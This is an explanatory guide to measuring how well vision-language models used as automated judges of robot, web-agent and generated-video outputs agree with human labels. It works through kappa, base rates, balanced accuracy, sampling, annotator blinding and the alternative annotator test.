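# Validating a vision-language model as an automated judge against human labels

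## What a vision-language judge does and what validating it means

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes pictures and text as input and replies in text. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, a small adapter converts those into a form a language model can process, and the language model writes a reply to the picture and the prompt together. Developers train these models on very large collections of images with captions or other matching text. The models often receive video as a series of still frames.

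A vision-language model can answer questions about an image, such as whether a robot has put the cup on the shelf. When researchers use such a model to grade another system's output, they call it a judge. They often use it zero-shot, with only a written prompt and no training on labelled examples of the grading task. Saurabh and colleagues tried adding worked examples to their prompt but dropped them because of the cost, as they lengthened the prompt from about 7,000 tokens (the small units in which a model takes its input) to about 64,000.

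Automated judges are attractive because the alternatives are expensive. One robot-learning experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of recorded attempts, and somebody has to decide which of them succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) lists several uses for a judge's answers, which can serve as rewards for training the robot, filter its training data, rank competing control programs, or signal the robot to try again. Scripts can check the work of software agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, but *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) points out that such scripts are costly to maintain and break when the interface changes, whereas a judge needs only the instruction and a screenshot. A generated video has no program state for a script to inspect. In *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a judge watches generated videos of mazes and puzzles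 and checks that the goal is reached and that nothing breaks the rules on the way, as a car would by driving through a wall.

Vision-language judges vary widely in how accurately they match human labels. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, was wrong on roughly one attempt in four. *Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025) reports at most 73% accuracy on human-labelled screenshots of macOS tasks. The judge in *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), built for web-browsing agents, matched human labels 91% of the time. No general accuracy figure exists for vision-language judges, so a project that wants to rely on one has to measure its own judge's accuracy.

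Validation here means making that measurement. People label a sample of items, the judge grades the same items, and researchers compare the labels with the grades. An item's human reference is the label that people's judgments yield, whether it comes from one annotator, a majority vote or a ruling on a disagreement. The validation set is the items that have both a human reference and a judge's grade. Sumyk and Kosovan's *CUAAudit* compares five judges with the success checks built into existing benchmarks instead of with human labels. This is easier to do at scale, but any errors in those checks also affect the comparison.

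### The forms of grade

The simplest grade is a yes or no, called a verdict. Saurabh and colleagues give their judge an instruction such as "Pick up the orange" and frames from a robot video, and accept only "Successful" or "Failure" as a reply.

A rating places the item on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. The VISOR judge also rates the quality of each successful attempt as high, medium or low, following written rules for each level. With ratings, some mistakes are larger than others. Saurabh and colleagues score the distance between the judge's verdict and the human reference from 0 to 5, where calling a high-quality success a failure is a distance of 5 and calling it medium is a distance of 1.

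A judge with a graded confidence gives the probability that the answer is yes. The *CUAAudit* judges, for example, return "done" or "not done" with such a probability. A researcher can get this number by asking the model for it or, with some models, by reading the probability of the answer token. The item counts as positive if the number is at or above a threshold. Some robot judges instead use a scale from 0 to 100 to report progress. A 50 on that scale means that the arm got about halfway through the task, and the judge might be completely certain of that.

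Finally, the judge may compare two outputs. In *BrowserArena* (2025), the judge receives the work of two web agents and picks the first, the second or a tie. Comparison suits tasks where "good enough" is hard to define, but the better output may still be bad.

A researcher can turn a rating into a verdict with a cutoff, or two ratings into a preference. The reverse is impossible, because a preference between two videos doesn't show whether either one passes. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a judge that grades social-media posts for relevance, makes the general point that labels on single items, preferences between pairs and numerical scores measure different things. A judge's good agreement with people on one of them is weak evidence that it will agree with people on the others.

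### Validation covers the whole instrument

A validation study of GPT-5 or Gemini as a judge validates the model only in the particular setup tested. Wang and colleagues define the instrument as the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric (the written grading rules), the scale, the decoding settings (which control randomness in the model's replies) and the threshold. For a judge of images, the definition also needs to include how many frames the model receives, at what resolution, and whether they are cropped or whole.

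That extra entry can matter more than any of the others. Nam and colleagues gave the same judge model the same browsing sessions in different input formats. When the judge first wrote out the evidence visible in the screenshots and then decided from that text, it agreed with people 89% to 97% of the time, depending on the length of the session. With three formats that fed it the screenshots directly, agreement fell to between 58% and 72%. *BrowserArena* reports a similar pattern on a much smaller sample of 25 tasks. GPT-4o matched people on 68% of comparisons when it had both animated screen recordings and a text log of the agents' steps, on 79% with the log alone, and on 48% with the recordings alone. The gap between 68% and 79% is only about three tasks.

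A change that improves a judge on average can still alter many individual verdicts. Navasardyan and colleagues cropped robot videos to the region that determines the outcome, without changing the model or prompt. On one source of 100 attempts, balanced accuracy (the average of the judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) rose from 0.74 to 0.81. On two other sources it fell by 4 points or more. Across the benchmark's 2,166 verdicts, the crop corrected 223 and made 160 wrong, changing about 18% of verdicts for a gain of a little over 2 points.

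Swapping the model is even riskier. He et al. kept their procedure and replaced Gemini 3 Flash with other models at a similar price. Agreement with people's preferences between videos dropped from 73% to 64% with GPT-5-mini, 59% with Qwen3.6-Plus and 48% with Claude Haiku 4.5, which is no better than chance. A prompt tuned around one model may suit that model better than others, which is another reason to validate the model and prompt together.

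The evidence on scales comes from text-only judges. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve people and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between people and models was highest on the 0 to 5 scale and lowest on the 0 to 10 scale, so changing the scale does more than change the units. Moving the threshold changes which items count as positive, so the old counts of right and wrong verdicts no longer apply.

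Changing any of these parts therefore requires a new check, and so does changing the items. The text-only study *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) gives a small example of good practice. When a newer release replaced one of the models whose answers the judge was grading, the researchers compared the judge's labels with their own on 21 answers from the new release before continuing to use the judge.

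### A worked example

In *OSCAR*, Wu and Gao (2026) built a world model for robots, a video generator that takes a starting image and a sequence of robot movements and produces a video of what would happen. They hope to use it to test robot policies (the programs that choose the movements) without running a real robot. They use a judge to decide whether the robot in the generated video succeeded.

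Their judge is a date-stamped version of GPT-5. It receives the task instruction and 32 frames spaced evenly through the video. It returns a 1 or a 0, a progress score from 0 to 100, and a one-sentence reason. It is prompted to return 1 only if the robot fully completed the task.

To validate the judge, Wu and Gao drew 100 clips of real robots that human evaluators had already labelled, 50 successes and 50 failures. The judge matched the human label on 78 clips. It recognised 33 of the successes (0.66) and 45 of the failures (0.90).

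| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: success | 33 | 17 | 50 |
| Human: failure | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

As a check on the reconstruction, the correlation between the two sets of labels in this table is 0.58, the same as Wu and Gao report.

Accuracy is the share of all items on which judge and human reference agree:

accuracy = (33 + 45) / 100 = 0.78

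Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of human-positive items that the judge labels positive. Specificity is the share of human-negative items that it labels negative:

sensitivity = 33 / (33 + 17) = 0.66

specificity = 45 / (45 + 5) = 0.90

The base rate is the share of items whose human reference is positive, here 50 / 100 = 0.50. Wu and Gao set it by drawing equal numbers of successes and failures, and accuracy depends on it. If the judge kept the same sensitivity (0.66) and specificity (0.90) on a set with only 20 successes in 100, its accuracy would be 0.20 × 0.66 + 0.80 × 0.90, or about 0.85, even though the judge had not improved.

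Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. The judge said "success" on 38% of the clips and people did on 50%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would say "success" on 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.19 of the clips and both would say "failure" on 0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31, for a chance agreement of 0.50. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judge covers:

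kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.56

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge in *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks on a computer, reached a kappa of 0.83 against two annotators on the final outcomes of 100 tasks. Comparing kappas takes some care because kappa can be low when positives are rare, even if nearly all the labels match.

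The table also shows that the judge is strict, since it missed 17 successes and let through only 5 failures. Other judges are lenient. Navasardyan and colleagues read Gemma-4-31B's reasoning and found that the model tended to call an attempt a success when the footage was ambiguous. The direction of error should therefore be measured separately for each judge.

The OSCAR validation tested the judge on 100 clips of real robots, but the judge is used on generated video, where objects may warp or vanish. Its sensitivity and specificity could be the same on generated video, but the 100 clips don't provide evidence that they are.

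### Three uses, and the evidence each one needs

*OSCAR* is also a convenient example because Wu and Gao use GPT-5 for three purposes. GPT-5 gives a verdict on single videos and compares pairs of videos made with different policies. Wu and Gao also combine its verdicts into a success rate for each policy.

When a decision depends on a single verdict, such as whether a robot should try again, the relevant figure is how often verdicts of that kind are right, which comes from reading the table down its columns. The judge's "success" verdicts were right on 33 of 38 clips (87%), and its "failure" verdicts on 45 of 62 (73%). Both figures would change with the base rate, and both average over easy and hard clips. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) show in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* how widely error rates can vary within an average. They took majority votes from panels of text-only judges and ranked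 the items by estimated risk of error without using the human labels. On one set of chatbot comparisons, the panel was wrong 34% of the time overall but under 20% on the safer half, which implies an error rate of about 49% on the other half.

A judge that is too strict can still make correct comparisons, as long as it is equally strict with both sides. If two policies truly succeed on 60 and 40 attempts out of 100, a judge with the sensitivity and specificity from the table would credit them with about 44 and 32 successes, which keeps them in the right order. But if the first policy tended to leave the gripper in front of the camera, and sensitivity for its videos fell to 0.45, its count would drop to 31 and the order would flip. Evidence that a judge can compare systems therefore has to cover those systems and use the same form of grading. Wu and Gao collected 1,365 pairwise choices by showing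 GPT-5 two generated videos at once, but their test on the 100 clips used yes-or-no grades, which cannot show which of two failed attempts people would prefer.

When a judge is used to estimate a system's pass rate, the share of its outputs that deserve a yes, individual mistakes matter less than whether wrong passes and wrong fails are equal in number. On the validation clips, the judge's pass rate was 38% and the human one was 50%. A judge with the same accuracy, 0.78, that missed 11 successes and passed 11 failures would report exactly 50%, despite 22 wrong verdicts. This use therefore calls for measuring sensitivity and specificity separately, on items like the ones the system produces. Agreement on the final rates is not a substitute. Wu and Gao found that policies' success rates in generated video came within 1.73 percentage points of the real ones on average, which is impressive, but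 this tests the video generator and the judge together. Navasardyan and colleagues raise the same objection to AutoEval, an automated system for evaluating robots, whose developers compared the whole pipeline with human evaluation without isolating the part that decides success. If a generator makes tasks look easier than they are and the judge is too strict, the two errors can offset each other, but they may stop doing so when either part is replaced.

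## Collecting the human labels

Wu and Gao validated their robot judge on 100 clips that evaluators had already labelled. Most teams have no such labels and have to collect them. They write a rubric, sample the items, hide the judge's grades from the annotators, collect several labels per item and resolve disagreements. They also reserve some labelled items for the final test and don't use them to tune the judge's prompt.

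### Writing the rubric

Human annotators and the judge need the same definition of success, and definitions tend to differ on partial success. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge agents that operate desktop software. The judge reads an agent's trajectory (the record of its actions and screenshots), scores it from 0 to 1 and accepts it at 0.75 or above. Three annotators sorted 960 trajectories into full successes, partial successes and failures. Agreement was 97% when only full successes counted as positive. But 406 of the 480 trajectories the judge rejected were partial successes, and if partial successes also counted as positive, agreement would be about 58%. The strict definition suits the paper's purpose of keeping half-finished work out of training data, but someone who wanted to know whether an agent had made progress couldn't use the 97% figure.

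Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe flaws in rubrics in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Their judge writes a new rubric for each web-browsing task, and they estimate that about half of its gain in agreement with people came from better rubrics. Early rubrics contained requirements that nobody had stated. For a task about finding a concert and some songs by its performers, the rubric also required ticket prices and web links, so a good trajectory without them failed. Other rubrics counted one mistake twice, first when the agent picked the wrong neighbourhood and again when it searched for hotels there. When the model wrote the rubric and graded the trajectory in a single step, it fitted the criteria to what the agent had done. People can make the same mistakes, so it is safer to write the rubric before looking at any outputs.

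The rubric must also specify whether annotators grade the outcome or the process, since an agent can do everything right and still fail the task because it hits a login wall. Rosset and colleagues collect separate labels for each, and their annotators agreed more on the outcome (a kappa of 0.57) than on the process (0.45). The annotators practised on 10 trajectories with known answers before they started labelling.

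### Drawing the items

Researchers can draw items in three ways, which differ in what the sample estimates without further calculation.

| How researchers draw the items | What the sample estimates directly | What they need for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| At random | All the rates, including accuracy and the base rate | Nothing |
| Balanced on the human label | Sensitivity and specificity | The base rate in the full pool |
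| Balanced on the judge's verdict | The share of accepted items that are good, and the share of rejected items that are good | The judge's pass rate in the full pool |

Random sampling is the simplest way to choose items for labeling, but it uses labels inefficiently when one outcome is rare. If a system succeeds on 5% of its attempts, 200 random items will contain about ten successes, and the estimate of the judge's sensitivity will depend on those ten.

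Wu and Gao avoided this by balancing their clips on the human label, which was possible only because the labels already existed. Their sensitivity (0.66) and specificity (0.90) need no adjustment, but the share of "success" verdicts that are right, 87% on the balanced clips, does. In a pool with 20% successes it would be

(0.20 × 0.66) / (0.20 × 0.66 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.62

When no labels exist, balancing the sample by the judge's verdict is usually the practical choice. The judge can grade the whole pool cheaply, and people then label equal numbers of accepted and rejected items. Shi and colleagues sampled 30 accepted and 30 rejected trajectories from each of 16 applications. Their annotators confirmed 475 of the 480 accepted trajectories as full successes and found 25 full successes among the 480 rejected ones. Raw agreement is (475 + 455) / 960, or 96.9%.

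In the full pool, however, the judge did not accept exactly half of the trajectories. Its acceptance rate varied from 46% to 59% by application, so the sample has to be reweighted to match. For the image editor GIMP the judge accepted 52%, and people agreed with 29 of the 30 acceptances and 27 of the 30 rejections:

agreement = 0.52 × 29/30 + 0.48 × 27/30 = 0.935

Shi and colleagues report an average of 97.0% for this figure across the 16 applications. Reweighting barely changed it because the acceptance rates were close to one half.

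Sensitivity can move much more. Write *a* for the judge's pass rate in the pool, *u* for the share of accepted items that people call positive and *v* for the share of rejected items that people call positive. Then

base rate = a × u + (1 − a) × v

sensitivity = a × u / base rate

With *a* = 0.53, the average over the applications, *u* = 475/480 and *v* = 25/480, sensitivity is 0.96. If the agent had been much weaker and the judge had accepted only 10% of its trajectories, with *u* and *v* unchanged, sensitivity would be 0.68, because the judge would have rejected far more trajectories and the same share of them would have been good. The raw counts give 475/500, or 0.95, in both cases. Shi and colleagues call 5.2% the false-negative rate, but it is the share of rejected trajectories that were good, whereas a false-negative rate normally means 1 minus sensitivity. The two are close here (5.2%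 and about 4.5%), but for the weaker agent they would be 5.2% and 32%.

Each item's weight is the number of pool items in its group divided by the number drawn from that group. Changing the judge's prompt later changes its verdicts but not these weights, which depend only on how the items were sampled.

*Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2026) also balanced its sample by the judge's verdict, in a smaller audit. GPT-5-mini judged whether models had answered questions about images correctly, which is easier than most judging tasks in this field because the judge sees the reference answer. From each of seven datasets, one author labelled 25 answers that the judge had marked correct and 25 that it had marked incorrect. Two of the 350 items had no clear yes-or-no label. The author and the judge agreed on 342 of the other 348 (98.3%).

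They did not reweight, so the 98.3% applies to a hypothetical benchmark in which all seven datasets are the same size and the judge accepts half the answers. In the real test set, the four datasets with no disagreements contain 91% of the items. Weighting the datasets by size gives 99.6%.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that their audit provides no gold label or accuracy figure, and they describe the six disagreements as differences between two competent raters, not as judge errors. They claim that the disagreements show no systematic bias, since the judge was stricter than the author three times and more lenient three times. Six items are weak evidence for this. All three stricter calls came from one dataset, on financial charts, and all three more lenient ones came from the other two, so the judge could instead have opposite biases on different material. Khanmohammadi and colleagues recommend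 a larger check by specialists for the medical and financial questions.

### Blinding the annotators

An annotator who sees the judge's grade may follow it. Rosset and colleagues measured this effect by collecting labels twice. Outside annotators first labelled 106 web trajectories without the judge's verdict, then saw the verdict and the reasons for it and could revise their labels. They changed 34 of their outcome labels, about one in six, and 31 of those changes went from success to failure, in line with the judge. Kappa between the judge and the human reference rose from 0.39 to 0.63.

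Some of the changes were surely corrections. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, but the judge identified a cheaper one in the results. The experiment can't separate annotators who noticed a real mistake from those who deferred to a confidently worded explanation. The labels from before the reveal are therefore the right ones for measuring agreement. The later labels are useful for finding mistakes in the reference, preferably with another person reading both arguments without knowing which came from the judge.

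Even the first round of labels was not fully independent of the judge. The annotators did not see the judge's scores, but they used the criteria it had generated for each task. If a criterion was missing, both the annotators and the judge were likely to overlook what it would have covered.

Annotators also shouldn't know which system produced an output. Someone who knows that a video shows the laboratory's new policy may judge it leniently, and an even-handed judge will then look biased against that policy. The interface that Khanmohammadi and colleagues used showed only the image, the question, the model's answer and the reference answer. Hiding a video's source may also require removing watermarks and renaming files. Items that the judge accepted and rejected should be shuffled together, because a block of rejected items would reveal the judge's verdict.

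### Several labels per item

A single annotator makes slips, and majority voting removes many of them. If three people are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

In practice, annotators' errors are not fully independent. If a wrong item in a shopping cart is visible for only one frame, all three annotators may miss it, and their vote will then be wrong too.

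Rosset and colleagues had two annotators label each trajectory and used a third opinion to break ties. For process labels, they took the median of the annotators' scores and counted 0.8 or more as a success. The two annotators disagreed on the outcome of about a fifth of the tasks. Dropping contested items instead of resolving them would make the judge look better, because those items are often hard. If an item has no answer, as with the two that Khanmohammadi and colleagues excluded, the report should give the number of such items.

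Keeping each annotator's labels after the vote is also useful. Shi and colleagues had three annotators, but their account of the audit doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with each other, so a reader can't tell whether 97% is better or worse than a fourth person would have achieved.

### Separating tuning from testing

Each prompt revision chosen because it raises agreement on a set of items fits the judge a little more closely to that set. Rosset and colleagues checked 32 versions of their judge against 140 trajectories labelled in-house, then tested the judge on a separate set of 106 trajectories with outside labels. Kappa for outcomes was 0.64 on the tuning set and 0.58 on the test set. The judge passed 1% of human-labelled failures in the tuning set and 8% in the test set. The two sets also differ in their tasks and annotators, so tuning may not explain the whole gap. But the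 0.58 comes from labels that annotators had revised after seeing the judge's verdict, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

Some of the improvement from tuning is luck. When Rosset and colleagues had an AI agent continue the tuning, identical prompts produced kappas from 0.64 to 0.71, because the judge writes a slightly different rubric each time. Choosing the best of many versions therefore partly selects for luck, which testing on fresh items reveals. The split between tuning and test items should keep all attempts at the same task on one side. Otherwise the test set contains near-copies of the items that shaped the prompt.

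### People's agreement with each other

A kappa of 0.45 between judge and human may be no worse than the kappa between two people on the same items. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether chatbots abandon an answer when a user attacks it with philosophical arguments. Its judge, GPT-4o, graded only text, but the same comparison applies to images. Two people labelled the same 30 responses and agreed on 70% of them, with a kappa of 0.395. Kappa between person and judge on those responses was between 0.405 and 0.469.

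Au and Noronha conclude that the main problem is ambiguity near the boundary between holding a position and partly giving it up, rather than a failing judge. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades, which fits this explanation, but thirty items are too few to settle the question. The benchmark is also too low to distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one. The sensible response is probably to clarify the rubric and label again.

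A judge can exceed human-human agreement, even though researchers often call it a ceiling. Suppose again that each annotator is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two annotators then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of yes-or-no items. A perfect judge agrees with each annotator on 90% of items, and with a majority of three on 97%. A judge that agrees with that majority on 82% of items matches human-human agreement, but it is right only about 84% of the time, less often than any of the annotators.

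Rosset and colleagues' main claim is that their judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, based on a kappa of 0.58 for the judge and 0.53 to 0.57 between people. But the annotators had seen the judge's verdicts, and the 0.58 measures agreement with a combined label, which is usually less noisy than one person's. With blind labels, kappa is 0.39 for the judge and 0.57 between people. Raw agreement is about the same for both, at 79% and 80%, so the claim holds on that measure but not on kappa.

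### The alternative annotator test

A fairer comparison measures how well the judge and one annotator each match the remaining annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this into a statistical procedure. It needs at least three annotators, and the paper suggests using 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, score the judge by the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label, and score the left-out annotator in the same way. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.
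2. Compute the judge's advantage, which is the share of items on which its score is at least as high as the annotator's. Compute the annotator's advantage in the same way. Ties count for both.
3. Choose an allowance, ε, for the judge being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's advantage is greater than the annotator's advantage minus ε. With fewer than 30 items, a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution should replace it.
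5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the p-values for the number of tests with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins.
6. The winning rate is the share of annotators whom the judge beats. The judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

Take an invented case with 100 yes-or-no items and annotators A, B and C. With three annotators and two possible labels, the judge loses an item only when all three people agree and it differs from them. Suppose this happens 8 times, so that its advantage is 0.92 against everyone. An annotator loses an item by disagreeing with the other two when the judge sides with them. Suppose A does this 10 times, B 7 times and C once. With ε = 0.1:

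| Left-out annotator | Judge's advantage | Annotator's advantage | p-value | Does the judge win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.003 | Yes |
| B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.011 | Yes |
| C | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.15 | No |

For A, the average difference is 0.90 − 0.92 = −0.02 with a standard error of 0.043, so t = (−0.02 − 0.10) / 0.043 ≈ −2.8. The correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. The wins against A and B remain significant, so the winning rate is 2/3 and the judge passes.

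The judge passes despite contradicting a unanimous panel 8 times and being clearly worse than C. With ε at 0, it would not beat any annotator. A pass therefore means the judge is an acceptable substitute for a typical member of this panel at this value of ε. Careless annotators make it easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting human-human agreement beside the result, and using more items and an ε below 0.1 when that agreement is low. Annotators who contradict each other at random can also make it harder to pass, because the comparison becomes too noisy for the judge to win.

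The test can separate judges that look alike on ordinary measures such as correlation. Six annotators rated features of skin lesions in photographs. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.73 and GPT-4o's at 0.67, yet Gemini beat all six annotators and GPT-4o beat none. All the models passed on colour but had trouble with shape, a weakness that a pass on the overall rating would have hidden.

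The procedure needs enough items from each annotator to test that person separately, which crowd platforms often can't provide. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes all three of the earlier test's authors, removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and forms a second panel by replacing one of the three with the judge's label. It then compares agreement within the two panels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works for more than two raters. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, the mixed panel's alpha falls short of the all-human alpha by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the all-human alpha).

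Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With their default prompt, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed. The image dataset CIFAR-10H has separate reference labels, which the average annotator matches 94% of the time. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, 8 passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

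The test is recommended only where agreement among the human annotators, measured by alpha, is at least 0.2, because in simulations a judge that answers at random can pass once alpha falls below 0.1. This threshold excludes some of the material that vision-language judges most often grade. Alpha was 0.12 for one set of preferences between generated images and 0.04 for a set of preferences between generated videos.

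### Errors in the human reference

Even careful labels contain mistakes. Researchers test judges on AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025), a set of 1,302 web-agent trajectories with expert labels. Rosset and colleagues had one expert re-examine 30 of the trajectories labeled successful, and the expert judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the task was to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent had chosen an item with a mobile screenshot.

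This was a small check by one person, and it couldn't have been usefully blind because all 30 trajectories carried the same label. The expert also applied the guidelines of Rosset and colleagues, so some of the 8 may reflect a different definition of success rather than a mistake. Because the check covered only labelled successes, it gives no information about good trajectories that the benchmark labels as failures.

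Errors at that rate would still distort a judge's measured accuracy. The agent stopped within its step limit in 595 trajectories, and the benchmark labels 312 of these as successes. If 8 in 30 of those success labels were wrong and every failure label were right, a perfect judge would agree with the benchmark on only 86% of the trajectories and have a measured sensitivity of 0.73. A lenient judge that accepted the mobile screenshot would be marked correct for doing so.

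Rechecking the human labels only on items where the judge disagrees with them biases the result in the judge's favor. Every correction turns a disagreement into an agreement, so the judge's score can only rise, and items on which the judge and the annotators made the same mistake are never reviewed. A fair recheck also includes a random sample of the agreements, weighted by how many agreements there are.

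## Measuring agreement on yes-or-no verdicts

Suppose a robot succeeds on only 10% of its attempts, and the OSCAR judge grades 1,000 of them. Wu and Gao tested that judge on equal numbers of successes and failures, where it matched people 78% of the time. If its sensitivity (0.66) and specificity (0.90) stay the same, the counts will be:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
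| Human: success | 66 | 34 | 100 |
| Human: failure | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 156 | 844 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is now (66 + 810) / 1,000 = 0.876, almost ten points higher than before, although the judge is the same. A program that always answered "failure" would score 0.90. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common successes and failures are, so when successes are rare, it mostly measures specificity.

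Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right. It was 0.87 on the validation clips, and here it is 66 / 156 = 0.42. A training set made up of the attempts this judge marked as successful would contain more failures than successes.

Kappa falls too. The judge and the human reference would agree by chance on 0.156 × 0.10 + 0.844 × 0.90 = 0.775 of the attempts, so

kappa = (0.876 − 0.775) / (1 − 0.775) = 0.45

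compared with 0.56 on the validation clips. The same calculation for other base rates gives:

| Base rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Precision | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.78 |

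Accuracy, precision and kappa depend on the base rate, so comparing them across datasets can mislead. Sensitivity and specificity stay fixed in this table only because the calculation holds them constant. A robot that rarely succeeds may miss the object completely, which is easy to grade, while a better robot's failures may be near misses, which are harder. The judge's specificity would then differ between the two.

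When exactly half the human labels are positive, kappa equals twice the accuracy minus 1, which gives a quick check on published figures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of text-only judges, reports an accuracy of 0.940 and a kappa of 0.879 for GPT-5.4 on one benchmark, close to the 0.88 given by the formula. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, accuracy is 0.836 but kappa is 0.457, well below the formula's 0.67. An unequal split between positive and negative labels can cause such a gap, as can ties, which that accuracy figure leaves out.

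### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the OSCAR judge, it is (0.66 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.78. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 at any base rate. Navasardyan and colleagues use the measure for FailBench, where some sources have many more failures than successes.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing a judge that will compare systems. Their argument starts from the pass rate that a judge reports:

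reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two systems, subtracting one system's reported rate from the other's leaves

reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The multiplier, called Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy shrinks differences less. For the OSCAR judge, J is 0.56, which shrinks a true difference of 20 points between two policies to about 11.

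Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 contained violations. Here a violation is the positive label.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| False alarms | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

B has higher accuracy and kappa, while A has higher balanced accuracy. A's practical advantage is small here, although Collot and colleagues call it the better judge. If two systems' violation rates differ by 10 points, A will report a difference of about 6.1 points and B one of about 4.9. But A flags more responses, so its reported rates also vary more from sample to sample. Near this base rate, the difference A reports is 25% larger than B's and its random variation is 24% larger, which nearly cancels the gain. B is preferable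 if a person has to read every flagged response, since fewer of its flags are false.

In simulations by Collot and colleagues, selecting a judge by balanced accuracy found the one that ranked systems best in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for accuracy. They drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing. The size of the advantage may therefore not carry over to judges good enough to shortlist. They also advise looking at the full table of counts. They consider plain accuracy suitable for choices between two outputs, where the labels are roughly balanced.

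### High agreement with low detection

A judge can agree with human labels on almost every item and still miss every case it was meant to find. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether models had accurately described the code they wrote. It agreed with one of the authors on 102 of 105 responses, but it had called all 105 descriptions accurate and so missed all three that the author had found inaccurate.

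With "faithful" as the positive label, sensitivity is 102/102, specificity is 0/3 and balanced accuracy is 0.5. Chance agreement is 1.00 × 102/105, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, depends on which label counts as positive:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

It is 0.99 if faithful descriptions are the positives and 0 if inaccurate ones are.

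The zero doesn't prove that the judge can't spot a bad description. Using the same rubric, it had earlier agreed with the author on 86 of 90 responses from older Claude models (kappa 0.84), which implies that about one description in six was inaccurate. The newer models made so few mistakes that the sample hardly tested the judge's ability to find them. Even a judge that catches half of all faults would miss three in a row one time in eight. On 45 responses that the researchers chose partly because they were hard to score, agreement was 43 of 45 and kappa was 0.65, which is possible only if the judge and the author both flagged the same two descriptions.

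Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found that text-only judges detected a small share of faults even when there were more to find. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with one labelled acceptable. About 20 crowd workers had judged each of 348 English pairs, and on 19 of them (5.5%) no more than half chose the sentence labelled acceptable. Tang and Qu asked three language models to make the same choice.

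The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. Approving every label would have produced about 94.5% agreement, so the models' score is no evidence that they can find bad labels. They found only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label people did not support, while a single person found 47%. A majority vote of the three models flagged 1.7% of all pairs.

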